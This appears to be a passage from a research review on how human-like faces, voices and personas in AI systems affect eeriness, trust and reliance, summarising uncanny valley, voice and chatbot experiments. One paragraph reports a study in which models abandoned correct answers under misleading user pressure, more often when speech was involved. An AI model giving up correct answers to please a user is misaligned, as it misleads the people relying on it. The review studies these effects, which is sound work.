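*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) takes its criteria for a real uncanny valley from two earlier reviews. A study needs figures at several levels of human-likeness, at least three according to one review and at least five according to the other. Participants, not the researchers, must rate how human the figures look. The study should measure eeriness directly, because people dislike robots for many reasons. The results must show a dip that departs significantly from a straight line, and the stricter review expects it between 50% and 100% human. Zombies and corpses, which Mori used as examples, are poor evidence because death disturbs people for other reasons.

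*Uncanny but not confusing*, by Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, shows the need for several levels of human likeness with a curve estimated from 122 robot faces and 60 human ones. At six universities in four countries, 358 people rated each face from −100 (extremely mechanical) to 100 (extremely human-like), and on a similar scale from creepy to friendly.

| Point on the curve | Human-likeness | Likeability |
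|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Final peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

Comparing only the first two kinds of face would suggest that human-likeness repels people, while comparing the first and the last would suggest that it attracts them. Many avatar experiments compare just two designs, so they can show which one people prefer but not whether an uncanny valley lies between or beyond them.

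This curve differs from Mori's in ways that matter to designers. People still mildly disliked the mechanical faces at the first peak, so making a robot less human-like did not make it appealing. The valley lay about 38% of the way from machine to human, which is outside the range that the stricter review expects. The faces people disliked most were recognisably robots, so a crude attempt at a human face may fare worse than a polished one. Realistic animals seem to provoke a similar reaction, so a non-human figure is not automatically safe either. The study used a single scale from creepy to friendly, so it cannot separate eeriness from ordinary dislike.

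### Why almost human faces seem eerie

One long-standing explanation is that people dislike not knowing whether they are looking at a person or a machine. Mathur and colleagues tested this by recording participants' mouse movements as they sorted faces into "robot" and "human", assuming that a wavering cursor indicates doubt. Participants were evenly split on faces about 71% of the way to human. The most disliked faces were much more mechanical, and almost everyone called them robots. The most ambiguous faces were not disliked on average, and doubt explained little or none of the link between human-likeness and liking. However, *Understanding the Uncanny* reports that both ambiguity and atypical features provoked aversion to human-like robots, so difficulty in categorising them may still contribute.

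Mismatched features are the better-supported explanation. A face with human skin and mechanical eyes looks wrong even when it clearly belongs to a robot. Mitchell and colleagues (2011) found that characters also seemed eerier when the human realism of the face and the voice did not match, regardless of any effect of the voice alone. However, in a 2024 experiment by Alimardani and colleagues, which Alipour and colleagues summarise, a mismatch between voice and appearance changed how human-like an agent seemed but had no significant effect on trust.

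Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed a third explanation in 2012. They distinguished two qualities people look for in a mind, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). They argued that a human-like machine is unsettling because it seems able to feel, and people think machines should not be able to feel. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) object that this explanation rested on a comparison of just two robots, one eerie and one mechanical. In their own series of six images from machine to human, the most human-like robot seemed the most capable of feeling, yet people found it pleasant. The eerie image stood out because it seemed more capable of feeling than the image before it but slightly less capable of planning and acting.

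None of the three explanations involves the quality of the machine's answers. An artist can correct mismatched eyes without changing the software, so a model can have a consistent face and still give bad medical advice.

### Trusting a robot with money

In an earlier study, published in 2015, Mathur and Reichling looked for a valley in trust as well as liking. According to Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, they collected photographs of 80 real robots built to interact with people. One group of online participants rated how human the faces looked, and another group of 342 rated how friendly or creepy they seemed. As the faces looked more human, liking rose, fell well below neutral and then partly recovered.

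Other participants played a game in which they could give imaginary money to a robot. The sum would triple, and the robot would "decide" how much to give back. Participants gave a fair amount to mechanical-looking robots, less to more human-like ones, and the most to those that looked most human.

This second valley is a less firm finding than the valley in liking, because accounts differ on how robust it was. Alipour and colleagues write that it did not depend on the emotion in the robots' faces and that it reappeared with digitally composed faces. According to Discover, it disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional robots, and the composed faces produced a clear valley in liking but not the same one in trust. Discover also quotes Mathur as calling trust "more context-dependent" than likeability, which fits the Discover account better than that of Alipour and colleagues.

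Oudah and colleagues repeated the game with their six images, 730 people and real bonuses. Participants sent the robot more than half of their money on average, except when it had the eerie face. They tended to send more to robots that seemed more capable of planning and acting. The researchers then gave 150 new participants a written description of whether the robot could plan actions and exercise self-control. Those who read that it could sent more, and the picture no longer made a detectable difference. This second test used only two of the six images, so a description might not fully offset a very eerie face. The result still suggests that looks matter most when people know nothing else about the machine, which is rarely true once they have used an assistant for a few days.

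The game also measures a narrow kind of trust. A player who keeps her money doubts the robot's integrity or goodwill, because she doesn't expect it to share, but she might still trust it to give an accurate weather forecast.

### Fifty-three studies of eeriness and trust

Alipour and colleagues found 53 studies that looked at both the uncanny valley and some form of trust, and 41 of them tested whether one affected the other. In 17, uncanniness directly reduced trust or something close to it. In 24, the effect depended on or worked through another factor, and in 10 there was no effect. Ten studies reported both a direct effect and one involving another factor, so they are counted twice. Seven of the other 12 studies did not produce an uncanny valley.

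| What the researchers measured | Studies testing the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Related judgments, such as competence or credibility | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions and choices, such as following advice | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

A direct effect appears in 11 of the 17 studies of trust, but in only 5 of the 17 studies of what people intended or chose to do. This count is crude because it gives a survey of 20 people the same weight as one of 500, and because Alipour and colleagues accepted each research team's own reading of its results. But the pattern would make sense if eeriness affected people's opinion of a machine more than their plans for using it.

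The loss of trust seems to depend on the robot's role and the user's age. In a study of 505 people by Jung and colleagues, an almost human robot lost less trust as a tutor than as a hotel receptionist. Tu and colleagues showed robot faces to 255 people and found the usual dip in trust among young and middle-aged adults, but people aged 60 and over trusted the robots more as they became more human-like. Even if eeriness makes some people more cautious, it may not have that effect on older users.

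The larger problem is that in 42 of the 53 studies, participants only looked at or read about an agent, in still images, videos or transcripts, rather than using one. Fifteen studies relied on still images alone. Forty-six measured trust only by asking people about it. The other seven observed a decision or some other behaviour, but five of those involved no real interaction, and the remaining two measured how competent a robot seemed. So no study in the review observed how much people trusted an eerie agent while they were using it.

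### Realistic doctors and presenters

Several experiments with avatars found no disadvantage to realism. In the largest, *The doctor's digital double* (Dai and MacDorman, 2018), 738 students played a patient whose blood test suggested diabetes. The doctor was either a filmed actor or a computer-animated copy of him with the same recorded voice. He was either kind or rude, and at the end a nurse announced either that he had won a fellowship or that a patient was suing him.

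Participants were slightly more willing to follow the animated doctor's advice than the real man's, by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, although Dai and MacDorman had expected them to take the real man more seriously. A kind bedside manner had a much larger effect, raising willingness by 0.45. Participants did not find the animation any eerier than the film, although an earlier study had found the same computer model eerie. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept an animated doctor, but not whether they would accept an eerie one. The rude doctor also scored higher on eeriness than the kind one, which exposed a problem with the questionnaire.

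A follow-up by the same researchers, which Alipour and colleagues describe, came closer to answering the question. It measured eeriness before the consultation, so the doctor's manners could not affect the ratings, and used five versions of the doctor, from a cartoon to a film of a real person. Participants found the 3D animations clearly eerier than the cartoon or the film. But eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the 441 participants thought the doctor was or on their willingness to follow his advice. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

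Baake and colleagues compared realistic and cartoon-like presenters in AI-generated videos about gene therapy for colour blindness. Their 491 German participants trusted the realistic presenters more, rating them higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. All three effects were small, with the largest for benevolence and the smallest for expertise. Mao and colleagues similarly found that human-likeness was more strongly associated with seeming well-meaning than with seeming capable.

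The study had only two levels of realism, and participants rated the "highly realistic" presenters an average of just 2.90 out of 5 for how real they looked. Baake and colleagues acknowledge that these presenters may not have looked human enough to seem uncanny, and nobody measured eeriness. The result does show that using a cartoon can lower trust slightly, but lower trust did not benefit viewers because every presenter read the same accurate script.

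In *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*, Canales, Roble and Neff asked 66 participants to imagine that a lump in their kidney might be cancer and to interview three doctors in virtual reality, one realistic, one a caricature and one in between. The style made almost no difference to trust ratings. But when participants chose one doctor for a second opinion, they picked the in-between style more often than chance would predict, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Forty-four people explained their choice by the doctor's qualifications or competence, and only three mentioned the avatar. Either the style influenced them without their noticing or the preference was a fluke, but the in-between style didn't put people off in either case.

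### Does eeriness protect people from wrong answers?

An eerie face looks the same whether the assistant's answer is right or wrong, but it could still help if it makes people uneasy enough to check answers more often, which removes errors. People might instead become less willing to accept any of its answers, which adds errors if the assistant is right more often than wrong, as the earlier worked example showed.

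In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its user can't tell which answers are right and accepts 85% of all the answers. She accepts 17 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones, making 29 errors. If an eerie face doesn't change her acceptance rate but prompts her to check a random fifth of the answers against a reliable source, her errors fall to about 23. For eeriness to work as a safeguard, people must respond to it by checking more.

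There is very little evidence that an almost human appearance makes people more cautious. The closest test is a lie-detection experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, which Canales and colleagues summarise. Participants judged whether a speaker was lying from different renderings of the speaker, ordinary video or sound alone. Their ability to detect lies did not differ significantly between these conditions. Software animates an assistant's face in the same way for true and false statements, so the face lacks even the cues that a human liar's movements may give. Canales and colleagues also describe a study in which people found an animated adviser eerier than the same person on video, but only the text of the advice changed their opinions.

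People can think more highly of a machine that they find eerie. In a study by Stein and colleagues (2020), which Alipour and colleagues review, 134 people saw agents with either a human-like body or a plain text interface. A human-like body run by a simple algorithm seemed especially eerie. People still rated the human-like agents as more useful, and their interest in using them again did not fall significantly. A user may therefore dislike an assistant's appearance and still follow its suggestions.

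Any caution that eeriness produces may also be short-lived. Paetzel and Castellano gave a robot a blended face meant to look uncanny and had 48 people play a guessing game with it. The players' mild initial discomfort fell after the robot introduced itself in a two-minute recording, and they thought it was more competent after playing. Better graphics also remove the discomfort. When Bae and colleagues (2024) showed 280 people videos of conventional digital humans and newer, hyper-realistic ones, only the conventional ones looked uncanny, although the newer ones still did not behave quite like people. If a company licensed a better face without changing the language model behind it, users would lose their unease while the assistant kept making the same mistakes.

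## How does a voice change what people think an assistant can do?

Better speech synthesis, like better graphics, can make an assistant seem more human without improving its answers. Many assistants have no face, so the voice is their strongest persona cue. It also gives listeners information that text leaves out. Spoken aloud, "The pharmacy closes at six" can sound certain or doubtful, and the speaker can sound like a young Scot or an elderly American.

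### What listeners hear besides the words

Naturalness is how closely a voice resembles a human's. Prosody is the pattern of pitch, stress and rhythm that makes a sentence sound like a question, a joke or a warning. Listeners use prosody and hesitation to judge how sure a speaker is. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Kirkland and colleagues in which filled pauses such as "um", speaking rate and pitch all affected how confident a speaker seemed.

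A pharmacist's hesitation before naming a dose is some evidence that she is unsure. A synthetic voice may hesitate only because a designer wanted it to sound relaxed, and such a pause is unrelated to the accuracy of the answer. Listeners also treat hesitation as a sign of a human speaker. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people with recordings based on telephone scams, and most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips as human. Several clips contained deliberate breaths and hesitations, which listeners described as natural and unpolished. Listeners also mistook several monotone human speakers for machines.

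Accent can also affect trust, though its effect may depend on how well the system performs. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested money with a talking system. They invested more when it had a standard southern British accent than when it had a regional one, such as Liverpool or Birmingham, but only if the system was giving them good returns.

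Synthetic voices also suggest an age and a gender. People judge synthetic voices on much the same two dimensions as human voices, valence (how pleasant the speaker seems) and dominance, according to *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*. Companies often choose voices to fit stereotypes. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), the information systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt says designers have given male voices to security systems and female voices to domestic assistants.

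A gender-neutral voice, which listeners do not readily hear as male or female, might weaken those stereotypes and so remove one source of mistaken expectations, but it would not tell users what the assistant can do. The stereotypes may also persist, because users often assign a gender to assistants whose makers say they have none. There is little direct evidence on whether such a voice changes how much users rely on an assistant. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared a clearly female, human-like voice with a machine-like voice that listeners placed near the middle of a scale from male to female. Participants followed the two about equally, but the voices differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gender.

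### From a natural voice to an independent agent

In *The Role of AI-Based Artifacts' Voice Capabilities for Agency Attribution*, Schmitt, Zierau and colleagues (2023) argue that a capable, natural-sounding voice leads people to think a system can pursue goals on its own. The psychological basis is stimulus generalisation, in which people respond to something new as they have learned to respond to something similar. This works much like elicited agent knowledge in the three-factor theory. Someone who asks a fluent assistant to book a restaurant may assume that it will try another one if the first is full.

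Schmitt and colleagues expect the strength of this effect to depend on how much agency the system really has, how uncertain the situation is, and who the user is. If they are right, a voice could mislead a user about an assistant's independence even when the user judges its accuracy correctly.

The paper is theoretical. Schmitt explains in LSE's account that the team drew on previous research and real-world uses, although LSE presents the conclusion that lifelike voices make people overestimate what a system can do as a stark finding. A direct test would vary the voice and then ask people whether they expected the assistant to start work unprompted or to check before spending money. The experiments by Cohn and colleagues and by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues asked neither question. They measured judgments of the answers or responses to advice.

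### Adding speech to text

Cohn and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,165 American adults. Each participant clicked a button to send a simulated language model 20 fixed questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. For some participants, each answer began with "Here's what I found", and for others, "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and the risk of relying on it if it was wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated the system as a whole.

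| Rating | Adding speech to text | "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the system | Higher | No clear effect |
| Trustworthiness of the system | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | Higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Risk if an answer was wrong | No clear effect | Lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check the answer | No clear effect | Higher for travel, but only with speech |

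The effects of speech were small. The published statistics imply that speech raised the human-likeness score by about a sixth of a standard deviation. For a typical participant, it raised the chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" from about 33% to 38%. For medication, one of the topics where mistakes matter most, the increase was roughly half as large as for the average topic.

The pronoun mattered even less. Saying "I" did not make the system seem more human, although some designers have treated it as an important human-like cue and Apple advised developers in its Siri guidelines to avoid personal pronouns. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made detailed medication answers sound like an expert's and career advice sound like someone's opinion. They also suggest that participants may have stopped noticing the pronoun, because it appeared only in a repeated opening phrase,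 while the voice continued through the whole answer.

The accuracy results are probably less certain than they look. The published standard error for the effect of speech on rated accuracy is about 0.004, but it is 0.03 and 0.04 in the analyses of risk and checking, which used the same participants. If the true standard error for accuracy is close to those, speech probably still affects rated accuracy, but the effects of the pronoun are much more doubtful.

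The human-likeness score included a rating of competence, so its strong correlation with trustworthiness partly reflects an overlap between the questions. For the risk question, participants rated how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one was, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more confidence in the answer. Participants who heard the voice thought the answers were slightly more accurate but said they would be no less likely to check them.

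### Following a voice's advice

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues measured what people did after hearing advice. Their 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence. A voice then either agreed or recommended a different diagnosis, and the participants chose again. The voice was expressive for half the cases, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm" (German for "um"), and flat with a lowered pitch for the other half. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and kept the explanations the same for both voices.

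Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The voice made no detectable difference to how often they switched. The published coefficients imply that, when the AI disagreed, a typical participant switched about 45% of the time with the human-like voice and 42% with the machine-like one. Across all participants, the AI disagreed only 162 times in each voice, so the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The evidence is firmer that the voice had little effect on how much the advice changed participants' confidence.

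Participants rated the expressive voice as more human-like, warmer, easier to understand and more trustworthy, but no more competent. If listeners mainly want to know whether the AI is good at diagnosis, a friendlier voice gives them little reason to change their minds.

The experiment measured deference but could not measure overreliance, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. A participant who switched may have abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Most participants were under 35, and they judged invented patients instead of their own symptoms. They also found both voices fairly artificial, so a voice that people cannot distinguish from a human one might have more influence.

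Earlier evidence is mixed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices between the same options. They also cite a survey that found human-like voices generally more likeable and often more credible, but not consistently more persuasive. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) studied people working in teams with a voice assistant. They found that a human-like voice made the assistant seem more or less human depending on how helpful its contributions were.

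### Moore's habitability gap

In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016), Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, gives a different reason for avoiding human-like voices. He argues that they make a system harder to use when its other abilities cannot match the voice. He builds on a curve that Mike Phillips presented in 2006, which relates a speech system's flexibility to its usability.

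A telephone system that accepts only "yes" or "no" is limited, but callers know what to say. Usability improves as the system accepts more kinds of request, until callers can no longer tell what it will understand. They then try things that fail, and usability drops sharply. It recovers only when the system can handle nearly everything they might say. Moore calls the drop a habitability gap. The curve resembles Mori's uncanny valley, but it plots usability instead of how people feel about the system.

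Moore connects the two curves through a mathematical model in which discomfort arises when cues point to different categories, as when a human voice gives clumsy replies that suggest a machine. Because the parts of a speech system vary in quality, Moore recommends designing the whole system to match the weakest one. An assistant with poor understanding should therefore sound like a machine, even if it could have a natural voice. In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces*, Moore (2019) extends the principle to other features. A small device should sound as if it has a short vocal tract, a device's tone should suit the material it is made of, and the complexity of its sentences should reflect its cognitive abilities. Jibo, a social robot with a childlike and slightly robotic voice, came close to what he had in mind.

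The curve illustrates an idea and does not plot measurements. Moore also cites a survey in which 13% of respondents used a system such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. The main reasons for giving up were inaccuracy and lack of privacy, which don't show that people were confused about what they could say. Luger and Sellen found in interviews that human-sounding assistants encouraged people to expect too much, which is closer to the problem Moore describes.

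In 2016 Moore also suspected that language might be all-or-nothing, because human conversation depends on each speaker working out what the other is thinking. He thought a general-purpose talking machine might be as impossible as a faster-than-light vehicle, and suggested studying how people talk to dogs as a more realistic model. That pessimism is now outdated, since people hold open-ended spoken conversations with language models and seldom have to wonder which phrases the system will accept.

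An old assistant that failed to understand a question usually had to say so, but a current model can give a fluent answer to a question it has misunderstood, which makes the failure harder to notice. Listeners may therefore not know which answers to trust, even if conversation has become easy enough to be past Moore's gap. Speaking to a model can also make it less reliable. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested how readily models abandoned correct answers under misleading pressure from the user. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, their average susceptibility score was 14.05 in text alone and about 18.5 when either the question or the user's follow-up was spoken. Adding a voice may thus raise people's opinion of an assistant's accuracy while also making the assistant easier to mislead.

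Matching the voice to the system's weakest part makes sense when that part, such as speech recognition, impairs every task. It works less well for an assistant that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A voice matched to its worst ability would encourage people to reject its best answers, as the uniformly humble persona did in the earlier worked example.

### Making a machine sound like a machine

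In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) propose a simpler rule, that every talking AI and robot should pass its voice through a ring modulator, a device or program that multiplies one signal by another. Film and television producers used ring modulators to make actors sound like robots, most famously the Daleks in *Doctor Who*.

Multiplying two pure tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. For a 200 Hz component of a voice and a 50 Hz carrier:

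sin(2π·200*t*) × sin(2π·50*t*) = ½ cos(2π·150*t*) − ½ cos(2π·250*t*)

The result contains tones at 150 and 250 Hz, each with half the original amplitude, and nothing at 200 Hz. A real voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has components at 200 Hz, 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. A 30 Hz carrier turns these into pairs at 170 and 230 Hz, 370 and 430 Hz, and 570 and 630 Hz. The new frequencies are not whole-number multiples of one audible pitch, so the voice sounds harsh and metallic.

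Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard carrier between 30 and 80 Hz, with an amplitude of at least 20%. If that means the modulated signal makes up a fifth of the mix, the 200 Hz component keeps 80% of its amplitude and the two new tones have 10% each, so most of the original voice would remain. Their samples use a 30 Hz carrier at 25% and 40%, and they expect companies to test and refine the settings.

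They chose the effect because it is cheap, works in real time and in any language, and could let listeners identify a machine from a second of audio. They accept that scammers will ignore the rule, but they expect most synthetic speech to come from large companies that could follow it.

### Recognising a machine and judging its ability

A robotic voice could help people recognise that they are talking to a machine and judge how capable it is. Schneier and Raghavan argue mainly for the first benefit. Moore has argued for both, and told Dazed, a culture magazine, that a company would not need to announce that a system was artificial if the voice made it obvious.

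Good evidence suggests that people need help recognizing synthetic voices. Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones, Study Finds* reports an experiment at Queen Mary University of London in which listeners mistook cloned voices for real ones 58% of the time and correctly identified human voices only 62% of the time. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) notes that people's confidence does not reliably track how well they detect synthetic speech. But these studies do not establish a remedy. Schneier and Raghavan cite no listening test of the ring modulator, and several readers who commented on their samples thought the voices sounded like a bad connection or over-compressed audio. A caller who blamed the telephone line could still believe she was talking to a person.

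A partial test of the second benefit was discouraging. Participants in the diagnosis experiment knew that both voices belonged to an AI, so any difference in their responses would have come from how they judged it. They rated the two voices equally competent and followed their advice about equally often. The machine-like voice was flat and low, without ring modulation, but there is no obvious reason why adding a metallic buzz would better help people judge diagnostic skill. It might even raise trust among people who assume that machines are accurate.

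### The cost to listeners

Schneier and Raghavan say that ring modulation does not affect intelligibility. But one blog commenter with slight hearing loss found the stronger sample almost too garbled to follow, and another commenter said that listening through headphones hurt. A few comments cannot show how common such problems would be, but they are a good reason to test the effect on people with hearing loss before making it a standard.

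Distorting an assistant's voice may most disadvantage people who depend on speech because they cannot easily read a screen. According to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, researchers found cloned voices easier to follow through background noise than the human originals. The advantage held for older listeners and for speech filtered to imitate a cochlear implant, but distortion could reduce it.

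Many other users would dislike the sound. MediaPost's *AI robotic voices shut down humans* describes nearly 4,500 comparisons of voices from nine speech models, in which monotone delivery was the most common complaint. Listeners also disliked theatrical voices and preferred emotion that suited the words. These preferences give companies a commercial reason to resist a rule that makes their product less pleasant than a rival's, but they do not show which voice leads to better decisions.

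Other methods can identify a machine without distorting its voice. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes two: telling the listener or hiding a watermark in the audio. Developers can train watermarks to survive compression and added noise, but a listener needs software to detect one. A spoken announcement needs no software, but someone who joins the call late or hears only a short clip will miss it.

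## Does a more human-like chatbot make people rely on it too much?

Telling people a chatbot is artificial does not stop them from finding it human-like. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) told 1,100 people they would be talking to an AI chatbot. After about four minutes of conversation, two-thirds still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like.

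*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots and describes overreliance as a common concern. The usual argument is that human-like cues lead people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, anthropomorphism raises their trust, and the extra trust leads them to accept wrong answers. If any of these steps doesn't hold, the argument fails, though the cues might still affect reliance in some other way.

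Ferrario and colleagues found little empirical work that connects the effects of human-like cues to advice for designers. They describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, in which human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses to text chatbots. But those responses included attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour, so the average cannot show whether cues that increase rapport or trust also change behaviour.

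### Making a chatbot seem human

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first asked what makes a chatbot seem human. Their 1,100 participants, from ten countries, chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. On a rating scale, 75% called the chatbot conscious. But when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and its labels often differed from those of human coders. Still, the contrast suggests that many people will agree that a chatbot is conscious when asked, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

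In a second experiment, the researchers used these answers to make a chatbot more or less human-like. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and created four versions of the chatbot by varying its design and sociability separately. The human-like design had a human emoji and a local name (Alex in English), wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner, while the less sociable ones kept to the facts and the task.

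The human-like design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Combining the two raised the ratings by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. The most human-like version also scored higher on most of the other qualities the researchers asked about, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

Cues make a chatbot seem more human, though the effect was modest and uneven. According to the paper's abstract, the increase was reliable in every country, but it was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. All four versions ran on the same model, which is sociable by default, so even the plainest version may have seemed fairly human. A starker contrast between versions could have had a larger effect.

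### Liking to talk and being willing to trust

After the conversation, participants played the money game from the robot-face experiments, with the chatbot as their partner. They had 100 points, worth real money, and could give the chatbot any part of them in the hope that it would return more.

| Most human-like version compared with the plainest | Difference, in standard deviations | 95% range |
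|---|---|---|
| Rated human-likeness | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Messages the user sent | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Points entrusted to the chatbot | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

The first difference and all three ranges were calculated from the published test statistics. People wrote more messages to the human-like chatbot but did not send it more money, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference in money of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Across the whole sample, the human-like version also did not significantly raise reported trust, which was measured partly by asking whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct.

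The rise in messages is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks. Everyone had to talk for at least four minutes and at most five, so the count mostly reflects the pace of the exchange. The sociable versions also asked follow-up questions, which invite replies.

The money result is better supported but, as with the robot faces, the game measures whether people expect the machine to share rather than whether they believe its answers. The researchers also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so its friendly manner gave them little reason to expect generosity.

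Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the cues did not raise trust because they did not change how competent people thought the chatbot was. They conclude that human-likeness raises trust only when people also see the system as competent and as sharing their goals. That is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary competence or goals.

The result is also compatible with a weak link between anthropomorphism and trust. The cues raised perceived human-likeness by 0.32 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of human-likeness raises trust by *r* standard deviations, and the cues affect trust in no other way, then the cues would raise trust by 0.32 × *r*. An *r* of 0.5 would give an effect of 0.16, which is outside the range in the table. An *r* of 0.3 would give an effect of about 0.10, which could easily have gone undetected in the game. The experiment is therefore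 good evidence against a strong link in casual conversation but provides little evidence about a weak one.

Surveys often find a closer association between human-likeness and reliance. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) asked 173 Americans about ChatGPT and Google as search tools. Of these, 113 used both every day, while 60 used Google every day and ChatGPT less often. On five-point scales, those who used both daily rated ChatGPT higher for human-likeness (3.97 against 3.03) and trustworthiness (4.30 against 3.47). They were also more inclined to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72).

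That answer may reflect overtrust, but it has other possible explanations. The daily users agreed just as much when the stated reason was ease of use (3.54), so human-likeness did not influence them more than convenience did. Someone who knowingly accepts some errors for convenience may also have an accurate idea of how often the system is wrong. The survey also cannot show what caused the association. People may trust ChatGPT because it seems human, or they may use it daily because they trust it and come to find it more human over time.

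Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning the versions at random, but their experiment has other limits. The conversations were short, casual and typed, and the experiment used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload error kept them from formally registering it. All four did the work at Google, which sells chatbots. Most importantly for the chain, participants never had to decide whether to accept an answer that might be wrong.

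### When a description makes a system sound human

People often read about an AI system before they use it, and journalists and marketers tend to write that such systems "know", "decide" or "see". *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that how someone presents a language model can change which mental capacities people think it has. This does not necessarily mean that it also changes how much they trust the model.

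*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a product more when it is described in human terms. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two shopping assistants or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One described the product in human terms, for example as thinking, acting on its own initiative, having neurons or telling the user things. The other described the same functions in plain technical language. Each of the 954 participants saw one product from every pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms, and chose the one they would trust more.

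People chose the product described in human terms 51.0% of the time when they thought of themselves as the user, and 50.9% of the time when they judged which product would give its users better output. Each percentage is based on nearly 5,000 choices, so a strong general preference would have been obvious.

Some products and one age group were exceptions. People chose the descriptions in human terms about 56% of the time for both personal assistants and recommender systems. For drones, people preferred the plain descriptions in the first study but not in the second. Participants aged 61 to 65 clearly favoured human terms. With so many products and age groups to compare, a few such differences would appear by chance, although the preference for human-sounding assistants is easy to understand.

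Participants' comments suggest that they paid more attention to what the product did than to the wording. One participant would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Others disliked both products and picked the one that could do less damage. Participants were likely to reason this way because they had to choose between two different products, and this may have hidden a small effect of the wording.

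This result may still be consistent with the travel-bot experiments, where one sentence changed what people expected. In those experiments, Khadpe and colleagues compared human metaphors that implied different levels of ability. "Toddler" and "trained professional" both describe people, but only "trained professional" suggests the ability to book a flight. A verb such as "knows" makes a product sound human without indicating how well it works.

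### From trust to accepted advice

Even if people trust a human-like chatbot more, they may not follow more of its advice. In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) had people cooperate on a task with an adviser that was a computer, a virtual character or a human. People said they trusted the more human-like advisers more, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was.

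Human-likeness increased the trust people reported in the questionnaire but made no difference to their decisions. The decisions matter more for calibration, and they followed the quality of the advice, as they should. The task probably helped, because people worked with the same adviser repeatedly and could see whether its suggestions worked. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine usually gets no such feedback.

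*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested people on a problem they could not have known about beforehand. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city that planned an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant ran on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget again.

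The assistant used the same prepared arguments for everyone. With some participants it was warm, greeting them, praising their questions and adding emojis. With others it tailored its explanations, using analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third group got both, and the rest got a neutral assistant with no tailoring.

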